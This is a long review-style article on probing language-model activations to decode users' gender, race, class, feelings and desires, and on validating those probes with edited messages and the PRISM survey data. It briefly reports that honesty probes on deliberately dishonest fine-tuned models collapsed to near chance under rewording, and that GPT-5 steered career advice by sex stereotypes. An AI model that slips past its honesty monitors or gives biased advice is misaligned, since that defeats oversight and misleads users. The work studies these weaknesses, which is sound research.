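The probes' readings for names matched US census data closely. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which for gender is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen female name above a randomly chosen male one. For Magistral, a French model, the area was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names.

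For occupations, they compared the readings with US labour statistics, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two lists are in the same order. The correlation between the gender readings and the share of women in each occupation was 0.87 for the Chinese model Qwen3, 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The correlation between the class readings and wages was 0.70 for GPT-OSS but only 0.40 for Qwen3 and 0.43 for Magistral.

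The readings also resembled people's stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, on scales for gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered about 80% of pairs of items as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68% for class, compared with 50% expected by chance. For class, the match was barely better than chance for clothes (51%) and music (53%).

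These figures show that the models have learned associations that hold across a population, but a model can learn these and still be wrong about individuals. If women made up between 45% and 55% of workers in every occupation, a model could rank the occupations perfectly by their share of women, for a correlation of 1, and still guess a worker's gender from occupation correctly at most 55% of the time. In an occupation where 90% of workers are women, a probe that returned "female" for everyone would match the statistics well and be wrong about every man.

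The census and labour data also can't serve as labels for the invented users. If a prompt says only that the user is a nurse, there is no correct answer for gender, because the user doesn't exist. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare averages with averages and don't claim more. They also note that their prompts reflect mostly American categories and that they have not established whether the findings extend to real conversations.

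The associations affect advice. When a user's stored preferences included sports associated with men, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male of two occupations 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. When asked directly for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98% of the time and requested more context. A person's sport is weak evidence of her gender and probably even weaker evidence of the career she wants.

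### Desires in negotiations

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, decoded wants directly. They used dialogues in which two speakers divide food, water and firewood, and others in which one speaker tries to persuade another. Each speaker had labels for belief, desire and intention. In the negotiations, the desire label rated the speaker's wish for each item as high, medium or low.

Their decoder was a second copy of the same language model. The first copy processed the dialogue, and the researchers inserted its activations from one layer into the second copy. They asked the second copy how strongly each speaker wanted each item. The second copy had not received the dialogue, so a correct answer had to come from the inserted activations or a guess.

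On the negotiations, the decoded answers about desire were right at most 41% of the time for Llama 3 and 37% for Qwen2.5. If each speaker ranked the three items in one of six possible orders, guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the activations probably carried some information about desires. The paper also lists scores for a "Base" condition, which it doesn't define. The Base scores for the two speakers were 40% and 45% with Llama 3, and 38% and 39% with Qwen2.5, so the decoded answers scored close to Base or below it.

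The best scores came from the first few layers, which Li and colleagues interpret as where the model encodes mental states. But activations in these layers still closely resemble the words of the dialogue, so it is at least as plausible that the second copy received something like the dialogue itself and inferred the desires from that. The score would then show that desires can be inferred from the text, but not that the first copy had inferred them. The paper reports no text-only baseline, which would help separate these explanations.

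The low scores in deep layers are also hard to interpret. At layer 24, Llama 3's answers about one speaker's desires were right only 2.4% of the time, far below chance. The second copy had probably stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because activations from a deep layer were in a form it could not use, though they may still have contained the information. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on each layer and again found the most accessible information in the early layers, but this would be expected if most of it came from the words themselves.

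Some scores in the persuasion dialogues were much higher. Qwen2.5's answers about what the persuader wanted were right up to 95% of the time, but its "Base" score was 98%. Persuaders may nearly always want the same thing, to persuade, in which case a fixed answer would do about as well. Unless we know how often each label occurs, the 95% is weak evidence that the model can tell one persuader's desire from another's.

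In a later step, the researchers trained the first copy's early layers to make the second copy's answers match the labels. Accuracy for the speaker's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.4% to 51%. In the persuasion dialogues, accuracy for the persuader's desire at layer 2 rose from 51% to 99%. These gains show that training can make a model's activations carry the labels, but not what the activations encoded about anyone's desires before training. Researchers who want to check an existing user model therefore have to leave the model unchanged.

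Li and colleagues do not explain who set the labels. If an experimenter assigned the speakers their priorities, the labels describe a role, as they do for Chen and colleagues' users. If annotators inferred the desires from the dialogue, the labels reflect a reader's interpretation of the text. In either case, they would not record what the speakers themselves wanted.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) decoded a model's own next step in a programming task, not the goal of a character or a user. The prompts listed two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Three tokens before the model began to write the code for a subtask, the decoder's description matched that code more than 90% of the time, as judged by another language model.

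In the study, the model goes on to write the code, so the researchers can compare the decoded goal with the code it writes. Tests on invented people lack this check. The researchers also inserted the decoded activations into a program in another language, and the model then carried out the same step, using different code, about 87% of the time on average. If a decoded desire passed a similar test by changing a character's behaviour in an unrelated story, it would be less likely to reflect only particular words. The test would still show only how the model continues a story, not what any reader or writer wants.

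### What an author can stipulate

If a novelist writes that Anna wants to arrive in Lisbon rested, nothing outside the novel can make this false. Researchers can likewise decide what an invented person wants, which allows tests that are impossible with real people. They can change what Anna wants and leave nearly everything else in the story alone, as Kwon did with messages about a birdhouse. They can give Anna and her colleague opposite wishes and check whether a probe assigns each wish to the right person. They can also explain her employer's rule in one paragraph and have her ask for the cheapest flight in a later one, to test whether the probe's output reflects her stated preference for comfort or the word "cheapest".

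In role-played conversations, the generating model receives the label first and writes the text to fit it, which is why a high score on invented users may not carry over to real ones. A probe trained on role-played travellers learns how often each kind of traveller uses a given word according to the generating model, and how many of each kind the researchers ordered. Suppose half the invented travellers care most about price, and the generator puts "cheapest" in 90% of their messages but in only 10% of the comfort-lovers' messages. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message with "cheapest" comes from a traveller who puts price first is

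(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose that only 30% of real travellers put price first and 80% of them write "cheapest", but that 60% of the others write it too, because their employers insist on low fares. The probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36

A probe that relied on this word would assign "price" a probability of 90% when the correct figure was 36%, and testing it on more role-played travellers would not reveal the error. If a survey showed that only 30% of travellers put price first, the researchers could correct for that, but the probe would still assign 79% because of the generator's assumptions about wording. To correct those too, they would need messages from real travellers and an independent record of what each one wanted.

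## Tests that change the wording

Researchers can test a probe without knowing anything about the person behind a message. They change only one feature of the message and compare the probe's readings before and after. If adding an emoji to a flight request turns the label "price" into "comfort", the emoji caused the change.

### One edit at a time

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to user attributes. Its author took 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and money, and edited them in ten ways. Five kinds of edit added an emoji, slang, a budget or luxury word, an emotional tone or a personal disclosure. The other five made the grammar more complex, degraded the spelling and punctuation, swapped in synonyms, changed American spelling to British or expanded contractions. This produced 520 minimal pairs, or pairs of messages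 that differ in one feature. The author ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and used probes like those of Chen and colleagues, plus one for mood.

The post measures changes in logits. A logit is the weighted sum that a probe computes before converting it to a probability p, and is equal to ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 is 0 logits, and 0.94 is about 2.75. An emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62 logits on average, more than any other edit, while random edits moved it by 0.035. Some edits also changed the label.

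| Edit | Reading | How often the label changed |
|---|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender | 15% of relevant messages, always from male to female |
| One emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% of pairs |
| One emoji | Mood | 50% of pairs |
| Budget or luxury word | Socioeconomic status | 27% of pairs |
| All lowercase or no punctuation | Education | 7%, downward |
| Typos | Education | 8%, downward with one exception |

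Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the status label in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words did so in only 1 of 16. "Cheapest" generally lowered the estimate, though rarely enough to change the label. More complex grammar raised the education estimate by around 17% and was a slightly stronger signal of education than explicit disclosures. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect on any reading. The spelling edits are the study's closest test of dialect, and the study has no probe for race, which models inferred from dialect in the experiment on demographic cues.

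A neutral message had a 0.94 probability of being read as male. An average emoji would lower that only to 0.89, so most labels stayed the same. The male default may also explain why every change was from male to female, since few messages were labeled female to begin with.

The author retrained the probes on three larger models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and found much the same pattern, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 with the original results. The author wonders where such consistent associations come from. One possible source is the probes' training data. If all four sets of probes learned from the same role-played conversations, and the women in them used more emojis, every probe would associate emojis with women whatever the models themselves had learned. Counting the emojis in those conversations would help check this. So would training new probes only on users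 who state their gender, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did.

In one demonstration, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the gender reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply offered more reassurance about anxiety. When the author pushed the activations back towards male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This suggests that the gender direction affected the reply, but the author warns against generalising from one example. The example is also unusual because the reading moved by about 4.2 logits, nearly seven times the average for an emoji.

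The study is a forum post, and all its messages are single turns. In a longer conversation, later cues might outweigh an emoji.

### Objections from readers

Several readers doubted the gender readings. "My husband and I" read as male at 0.97, higher than "My wife and I" at 0.95, and "as a mum of three" lowered the male reading only to 0.50. The author replied that the last figure looks less odd in logits. From a starting point of 2.75, "dad of three" raised the reading to 5.5 and "mum of three" lowered it to 0. The two effects were equal and opposite, but because the default was male, the mother's disclosure only cancelled it.

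The order of husband and wife is harder to explain. The author checked further and found a consistent difference of about 0.56 logits, although "I have a husband" did read as female. The author attributes the difference to a gendered word for someone else partly pulling the reading towards that person's gender. If so, the probe sometimes fails to separate the user from other people in the message.

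Another reader suggested that the male default came from the probe rather than the model, in which case the probe could show the direction of a change but not the correct level. The author first answered that the training data contained equal numbers of men and women, but a probe trained on long conversations full of cues can still lean one way on a short message that has none. A more informative check was to ask the model directly after one neutral message. The model answered "male" 78% of the time, while the probe's figure was 85%. The author concluded that the model has a male default, but that the probe may add some bias.

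A third reader asked how accurate the readings were and whether the author had messages from people of known gender to check them against. The post reports no such comparison, so it shows how sensitive the readings are to wording but not how often they are wrong.

### Style as evidence and style as a confound

A probe's response to an emoji may be correct, because men and women may use emojis at different rates. By Bayes' rule, the reading in logits should move by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often women than men would add that emoji to such a message. A movement of 0.62 logits is correct if the ratio is e^0.62, or about 1.9. If women and men add the emoji equally often, any movement is an error. Researchers need messages from real people to tell these cases apart.

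This comparison also requires calibrated probabilities, which probes often don't produce. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether medical answers were correct. The average gap between the probes' confidence and their accuracy was about 34 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores on separate examples reduced it to 13.5 points.

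Chen and colleagues' test on Reddit comments gave some evidence that a probe can detect gender from writing, and *What Kind of User Are You* (2025), a conference poster, reports 89.5% accuracy in a similar test. But neither result separates the effect of the comments' style from the effect of their subject.

If a woman adds an emoji on Monday and leaves it out on Friday, a probe's reading of her gender may change even though her gender hasn't. Desires are harder to test because they do vary. If the traveller writes "PLEASE get me a decent seat" after a bad night, the capitals may be good evidence that she wants comfort more than usual. Researchers therefore shouldn't require a probe for desires to ignore style altogether.

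Style is a confound when researchers claim that the probe detects the want itself. Suppose travellers who apologise a lot prefer comfort more often than others do. A probe that detected only apologies would beat chance on real travellers, but it would misclassify blunt travellers who want comfort and apologetic ones who want a low fare. An overall accuracy score wouldn't show whether the probe was detecting the apologies or the preference for comfort.

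### Changing the words or the meaning

One way to find out is to reword a text while keeping its meaning. No study described here does this for a user's desires, but several do it for probes of truth or honesty, and their results differ widely. They score the probes by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The worst result comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of synthetic dishonesty. A direction for honesty scored at least 0.9997 on questions with their original wording. The researchers then reworded 106 held-out questions by swapping words, restructuring sentences or translating them into another language and back. Scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five kinds of model, even when only individual words had changed.

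In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The rewording accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the activations that separated right from wrong. But the rewording only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the unchanged answer, which is a much easier test than paraphrasing the whole text.

Mishra and colleagues changed the style more thoroughly. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an informal internet post. Probes trained on the textbook style scored 0.775 on average, and 0.095 less on the other styles. Guessing scores 0.5, so the probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, though the researchers call them largely robust to style. Training on all four styles recovered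 0.061 of the lost 0.095.

The researchers also tested the textbook-trained probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted. The scores were 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller ones. On questions from another medical exam, the average score fell by 0.21, about twice as much as when only the style changed. Similarly, a probe for desires that works on paraphrased messages could fail on messages from a different booking site.

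The opposite test changes the meaning and keeps nearly all the words. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs the statements differed by the word "not", and other pairs also included freely rephrased opposites. The study used two measures of whether the probe treated the statements in a pair as opposites. In the larger models, these measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the two kinds of pair. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322, which suggests the probes responded to negation and not just to an extra word. A similar test for desires could compare "I care about legroom" with "I don't care about legroom".

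In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. They then gave the model almost identical messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose. The readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In the traveller's case, researchers could keep the phrase "I can spend up to" and vary the sum.

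### A crossed design for a desire

Researchers can also vary the meaning and the wording independently in the same experiment. Neplenbroek and colleagues did something similar with demographic attributes, using simulated users who either stated an identity or gave none, and then discussed either neutral or stereotyped interests. When users gave no identity, Gemma's probe returned "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations about neutral interests and 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian ones. When users with such interests had stated another race, the probe still returned the stereotyped group more often than the stated one, but the effect was weaker. Chen and colleagues' conversations could not have shown this because they conveyed the attribute mostly through stereotypes.

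For the traveller, one factor is the evidence about what she wants, which is either "I want to spend as little as possible" or "I want to arrive as rested as possible". The other is framing. The blunt version of her message begins "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday", and the apologetic one begins "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly book me a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday?" The scores below are invented and given in logits, positive for "comfort" and negative for "price".

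| Evidence in the message | Blunt | Apologetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wants low cost | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Wants comfort | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The effect of the want is the average difference between the rows:

[(1.0 + 2.0) + (1.8 + 0.4)] / 2 = (3.0 + 2.2) / 2 = 2.6

The effect of the framing is the average difference between the columns:

[(−0.4 + 2.0) + (1.8 − 1.0)] / 2 = (1.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.2

The interaction is how much the effect of the want changes with the framing:

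2.2 − 3.0 = −0.8

The probe labels all four messages correctly, but the framing has almost half as much influence on its score as the stated want. By Bayes' rule, the framing's effect of 1.2 logits would be correct only if travellers who want comfort apologised about 3.3 times as often as those who want a low fare. The negative interaction means the stated want has less influence on the score when the traveller apologises. If the statement and the apology were independent pieces of evidence about the want, their logits would add and the interaction would be zero.

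Measuring the interaction in probabilities would make it harder to interpret, because the same influence looks smaller near the end of the scale. Adding one logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

A third row should contain messages that state no preference. Suppose the blunt version scores −0.5 and is labelled "price". If an apology adds 1.2, the apologetic version scores 0.7 and is labelled "comfort", although the traveller has mentioned neither. Testing only clear statements would not reveal this change.

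One set of four messages isn't enough, because the result might depend on Lisbon or on the particular apology. Researchers could write 50 sets about different trips, with varied apologies and phrases that the probe had not seen in training, and calculate the three effects for each set. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 2.0 across trips, the standard error of its average would be 2.0 / √50, or about 0.28, so an average of −0.8 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

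People who don't know the purpose of the study should also read the messages and rate how strongly each writer wants comfort or a low fare. If they rate the apologetic traveller's desire for comfort as weaker, the edit has changed the desire as well as the framing.

### Whose desire the probe reads

A probe can respond to a want in the text and attribute it to the wrong person. Researchers can test for this by keeping the want the same and changing who has it.

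| Variant | Example | User's own preference | Other preference in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted friend | "My friend says, 'I'd pay anything to arrive rested.' I want to spend as little as possible." | Price | Comfort (the friend) |
| Request for someone else | "I'm booking for my mother, who needs to arrive rested. I always take the lowest fare myself." | Price | Comfort (the mother) |
| Role-play | "Write a scene in which a banker demands a wider seat." | Not stated | Comfort (the banker) |

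The quoted friend is the simplest case. Researchers can swap the two wants, so that the friend prefers low fares and the user prefers comfort, and measure each person's influence separately. If changing the user's want moved the score by 2.6 logits and changing the friend's moved it by 2.1, the probe would mostly be detecting which wants the message mentioned.

In the request for the mother, the right label depends on the purpose. The user would choose a low fare for herself, but for this booking she wants her mother to arrive rested. Researchers have to decide which of these wants they are testing for before they see the scores. The role-play needs a third label such as "no information", which Neplenbroek and colleagues included in their probes. A probe limited to "price" and "comfort" has to return a preference the user never expressed.

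These tests are needed because some existing probes mix people up. *What gives you away* notes that the mood probe only partly separates the user's emotion from the general tone of the conversation, so the high rate of mood changes after an emoji may have little to do with how the user feels. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and don't by themselves track any one person's state over time. They took their readings just before the assistant's reply, and the "loving" direction was active for all 12 example messages, including one about a break-in. They connect this with the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. A probe for desires at the same position could likewise pick up the reply the model is preparing.

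Other studies use methods that track which person an attribute belongs to. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) decodes complete statements, such as that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, so a probe that finds the right occupations but assigns them to the wrong people fails. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a test in which a different user takes over mid-conversation, with or without an announcement, to see how long the model takes to adapt. Its probes decode age, but the same test could switch from a thrifty traveller to one who wants comfort.

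A related design separates what a user believes from what is true. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a blog post, used a language model to play users who believed, doubted or were unsure about 121 claims, such as "honey goes bad". After three to six turns on other subjects, the user returned with a neutral question. Two probes then used the same Qwen3-8B activations, one to predict the user's belief and the other to predict whether the claim was true. On claims that were not in the training data, the belief probe was right 81.7% of the time and the truth probe 78.3%, compared with 57.9% and 54.5% for classifiers based on word counts. Word counts from the opening message alone identified the user's belief 86.4% of the time, so the later reading is a better test of the belief probe.

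The author then blocked the model's final position from using the user's first message directly, and retrained the probes. Their accuracy at identifying the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, but their accuracy at identifying the truth stayed above 80%. The belief probe therefore depended on what the user had written, not just on the facts. But the conversations were not designed to contrast the user's belief with another person's, so the probe might have detected any belief expressed in that message. Adding the traveller's friend would test this for desires. If blocking the friend's words changed the label for the traveller, but blocking the traveller's own words did not, the probe would be detecting the friend's desire instead of the traveller's.

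## Tests against what people say about themselves

Editing a message can show that an emoji changed a probe's reading, but not whether either reading was correct. The most direct way to find out is to ask the writer, which requires text and survey answers from the same person. Chen and colleagues collected both from 19 people, but they asked only about age, gender and education.

### The PRISM dataset

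*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection that also covers preferences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They first completed a survey that included demographic questions and asked them to describe their values and write instructions for an AI model, including anything they didn't want it to do. They then used sliders to rate the importance of qualities in a model, such as being factual, safe, creative or in line with their values. The software recorded each slider position as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't display the number.

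Most participants then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer, and the conversation continued with the model she rated highest. Afterwards she rated how well that model had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had influenced her choice. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to one person's survey.

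These preferences concern chatbots rather than flights, but real people stated them, and the same people wrote messages that researchers can run through a language model. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, points out that few datasets allow researchers to study individual preferences in this way. However, PRISM differs from ordinary chatbot use because the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, the instructions steered many conversations towards controversy, and the models were told to keep their answers to about 50 words.

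### What the model assumes and what the user answered

The main test of a decoder on PRISM is the study by Choi and colleagues, which the research organisation Transluce published in November 2025. It decodes gender and other demographic attributes, not preferences, but it compares the decoded attributes with both the PRISM survey and the model's assumptions.

To find the model's revealed belief, the researchers add a question to the conversation, such as where to renew a driver's licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the answer and picks the value that the answer implies from a list that includes "none of the above". It judges each answer several times, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers average over answers and judgements to get a probability for each value, and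 take the most probable value as the revealed belief.

Training a decoder takes many examples in which the revealed belief is known, so the researchers generated a collection called SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes. Each example pairs an instruction to the chatbot that indicates the user's attribute with a user question whose answer depends on it. For instance, the instruction might indicate that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the intended value, and fitted it more clearly than the answer it gave without the instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed. Decoders trained without this filter were generally no better at reading attributes, and often worse.

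The decoder began as a copy of the model under study. It received the model's activations from the user's question, but not from the instruction. A question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder had to find the answer in information the model had carried over from the instruction. One version, trained on 74 of the attributes, could also read the six left out of its training, including gender. So it might also answer a question about what a user wants, but the study didn't test this.

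The hints in PRISM conversations are much weaker, and most follow-up questions biased the result. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Asking for an imaginary Wikipedia summary box about the user, or an imaginary obituary, worked better. The researchers kept a conversation if both of these requests produced the same gender, whether or not it matched the survey.

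On these conversations, the decoder matched the gender that users reported in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases. The filter removed conversations in which the model's assumption was unstable, so these figures might be lower for PRISM users in general. Choi and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining conversations came from women. If 60% did, a program that always answered "female" would be nearly as accurate as the decoder.

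The figures of 61% and 73% don't show how often the model itself was right. Suppose both come from the same 100 conversations and gender has two values. The model is then right whenever the decoder agrees with both the survey and the model, or with neither. If all 61 matches with the survey are among the 73 matches with the model, the decoder disagrees with both in the other 27 conversations, so the model is right in 61 + 27 = 88. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, they share 34 conversations and the decoder always agrees with at least one of the two, so the model is right in only 34. A study meant to distinguish the decoder misreading the model from the model misreading the person should therefore also report how often the model's revealed belief matches the survey.

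### Which labels to train on

Choi and colleagues also trained linear probes on PRISM, using the users' reported gender as the label. These probes predicted the model's revealed belief less well than the decoder did, even though the decoder had never trained on PRISM. The labels aren't the only difference between the two methods, because the decoder is a whole language model that reads the user's last message, while the probes read only five tokens that follow it. But training on reported gender instead of the model's belief could by itself produce such a gap.

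Suppose 100 travellers ask for the cheapest flight. The 40 who mention that their employer is paying put comfort first, and the other 60 put price first. The model's activations encode the mention of the employer, but the model recommends budget hotels to all 100, so its revealed belief is that everyone puts price first. A probe trained on the travellers' survey answers can use the mention of the employer to label everyone correctly, but it will then match the model's revealed belief for only 60 of them. A probe trained on revealed beliefs will match the model for all 100 travellers and be wrong about what 40 of them want.

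Training a probe on survey answers favours any cue in the activations that predicts the answer, including cues that don't affect the model's behaviour. When the model represents someone incorrectly, training also moves the probe's output away from that representation and towards the person's answer. Researchers may learn more about the traveller from such a probe, but it is a poor guide to which hotel the chatbot will suggest.

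The larger Llama-3.1-70B gave weaker results on PRISM, where its decoder matched reported gender 47% of the time. PRISM's recruiters balanced men and women where they could, so always giving the same answer would probably have done about as well. Direct questions did worse, at 26% when the model could answer freely and 6% when it had to pick from a list. The researchers suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. They also note that gender is sensitive for a model to state, and that the 8B model may do well on direct questions because its training to refuse was weak. If so, the larger model's low scores on direct questions may mostly reflect refusals to guess, like the 10% that Chen and colleagues got from their chatbot.

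For the 70B model, and for every attribute other than gender, the researchers found only heavily biased follow-up requests, so they could compare those readings only with the survey, not with a revealed belief. This would be a serious obstacle to checking decoded desires. A request for hotel suggestions might produce mid-priced hotels for nearly everyone, which would look like a belief that everyone wants moderate comfort. Researchers could compare the suggestions with those the model makes without an earlier conversation, as Choi and colleagues did for SynthSys, but that would help only if the conversation changed the suggestions measurably.

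### Whether the decoder follows the model

A decoder can match a model's revealed belief by detecting something that merely accompanies it. To test for this, Choi and colleagues used invented users whose messages hinted at a gender, country, occupation or religion, for instance by describing a daily bowl of kimchi stew. They changed the model's activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder would output a different value for that trait. They then put the edited activations back into the model and examined its answers.

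The model's answers usually changed to the new value as well when the decoder used every layer. They changed much less when it used only layer 15, although the two decoders read attributes about equally accurately. Even the every-layer decoder's readings tracked the model's answers closely only for gender. For the other attributes, the two often diverged during the edit.

In another test, the researchers identified small groups of 14, 26 and 8 units in the network that influenced whether the model treated a user as being from France, India or South Korea. When they strengthened a group, the model became more likely to name that country, and the decoder's reading changed with it, although the decoder had never trained on such edits. This is fairly good evidence that the decoder follows the model when the cues are obvious. The researchers did not try these edits on PRISM conversations, where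 the cues are subtle.

### Feelings that writers reported

Feelings resemble desires more than gender does, because no document records them and the person who has them is usually the best witness. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) predicted four feelings from the activations of older language models: valence (how positive someone feels), arousal (how energetic), empathy and distress. They used ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts quantities and is trained with the L2 penalty, and never put the same person's texts in both training and test data.

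The valence and arousal labels came from 120 workers in the US service industry. Over several two-week periods, they wrote short essays about how they felt, up to three times a day, and marked their feelings on a grid. The empathy and distress labels came from 180 crowdworkers who wrote essays about news stories in which someone or something was harmed.

The crowdworkers who wrote the essays rated their own empathy and distress. Their empathy score is the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, for words such as "tender" and "moved", and their distress score is the average of eight. *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes the source data as containing "third-party annotations (empathy and emotion)", but that applies to conversations the crowdworkers held later, in which other people rated each turn. The 2023 data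 that Soni and colleagues added, which Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues (2023) describe, came from the same original collection, so all four labels are self-reports.

The table gives correlations for GPT-2, an early general model, and for HaRT, a model designed to take a writer's earlier texts into account. For both models, the probe used activations averaged over all words.

| Self-report | GPT-2, single essay | HaRT, single essay | GPT-2, person's average | HaRT, person's average |
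|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Distress | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The probe accounts for about 41% of the variation in valence (a correlation of 0.64) and about 12% of the variation in arousal (a correlation of 0.34). With only 120 people, the correlation of 0.18 for a person's average arousal could be due to chance.

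Valence was easier to predict as an average over months than for a single essay, while empathy was easier to predict for a single essay. A study of desires would also need to distinguish what people usually want from what they want at the moment. A probe might identify travellers who usually prefer comfort but miss that one of them wants a low fare today, or it might detect today's wish but miss the usual preference.

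HaRT also keeps a running list of numbers meant to represent the author. On its own, this list predicted a person's average valence less well than the ordinary word activations did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.73. Results also depend on which word positions researchers read. When they used GPT-2's activations at the last word only, the correlation for average arousal fell from 0.18 to −0.14.

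Soni and colleagues report no text-only baseline, which makes the higher figures hard to interpret. The service workers were writing about how they felt, so counting words like "exhausted" and "great" might predict valence nearly as well. In the empathy data, the crowdworkers read articles from a pool of 100, with at least two people per article, so splitting the data by person can still put essays about the same article in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn that essays about a drowned child usually come with high distress scores, and then predict a new writer's score correctly without detecting anything particular to her.

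Results on separate test data were lower. Giorgi and colleagues trained a version of the model RoBERTa for the task, and it reached 0.63 for empathy and 0.48 for distress on a fixed set of 83 essays. The best scores among seven competing teams were 0.52 and 0.40. In another part of the competition, four teams tried to predict how empathic a person had seemed to their conversation partner. Their highest correlation was 0.19, and none was statistically significant. The two tasks used different texts as well as different labels, but the results suggest that how well "empathy" can be predicted can depend heavily on how it is defined.

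### How self-reports go wrong

A survey answer depends on the question. PRISM participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, fluent and helpful, and the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Since nearly everyone agreed, these answers barely distinguish one person from another, and a probe that always returned 87 would have a small average error. A traveller could rate both comfort and a low price at 90. Asking her to rank them, or to say what she would pay for a wider seat, would produce a more informative and possibly different label.

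The answer format can also introduce errors. When PRISM participants rated chatbot replies, their scores clustered at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, its starting point. A score of 50 may mean that the reply was mediocre or that the participant never touched the slider. Question order can also affect answers, and researchers can't measure that effect if everyone answers in the same order.

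People may also give answers that reflect well on them, which researchers call social desirability bias. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that participants claimed to value safety more than they did. When participants rated a reply highly for being factual, fluent or helpful, they usually also said that this quality had influenced their choice of model, but the connection was much weaker for safety.

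This bias is a particular problem for probes because it can affect the text and the survey in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 travellers want comfort but think it self-indulgent, so they write thrifty messages and tick "price" in the survey. A probe that labels all 20 "price" gains 20 points of accuracy when scored against the survey, even though it is wrong about what they want. Such shared mistakes raise a probe's score, whereas random mistakes in a survey usually lower a good probe's score. The crowdworkers in the empathy data rated their compassion just after writing about a victim, so someone who exaggerated in the essay had reason to exaggerate in the rating too.

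Another difficulty is that surveys ask about preferences in general, while a message concerns a particular moment. In PRISM, the importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had influenced their choices. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations besides social desirability. People may struggle to describe their preferences in the abstract. Someone who cares about safety may have had no conversation in which it was relevant, may have found none of the replies safe, or may have found a provocative model entertaining for the length of a paid task. About 10% of the participants weren't familiar with language models at all, so they may never have had reason to think about the qualities they were rating.

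A probe's reading can therefore differ from a survey answer even if both are correct. If the traveller says she generally puts comfort first and then books a fifty-minute flight, a reading of "price" may be accurate for that booking. To test this, researchers would have to ask her about the flight when she requests it, as researchers did with feelings in the study of service workers.

### A test for a self-reported desire

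No published study seems to have decoded a person's desire from a model's activations and compared it with what that person said they wanted. PRISM contains most of what such a study would need.

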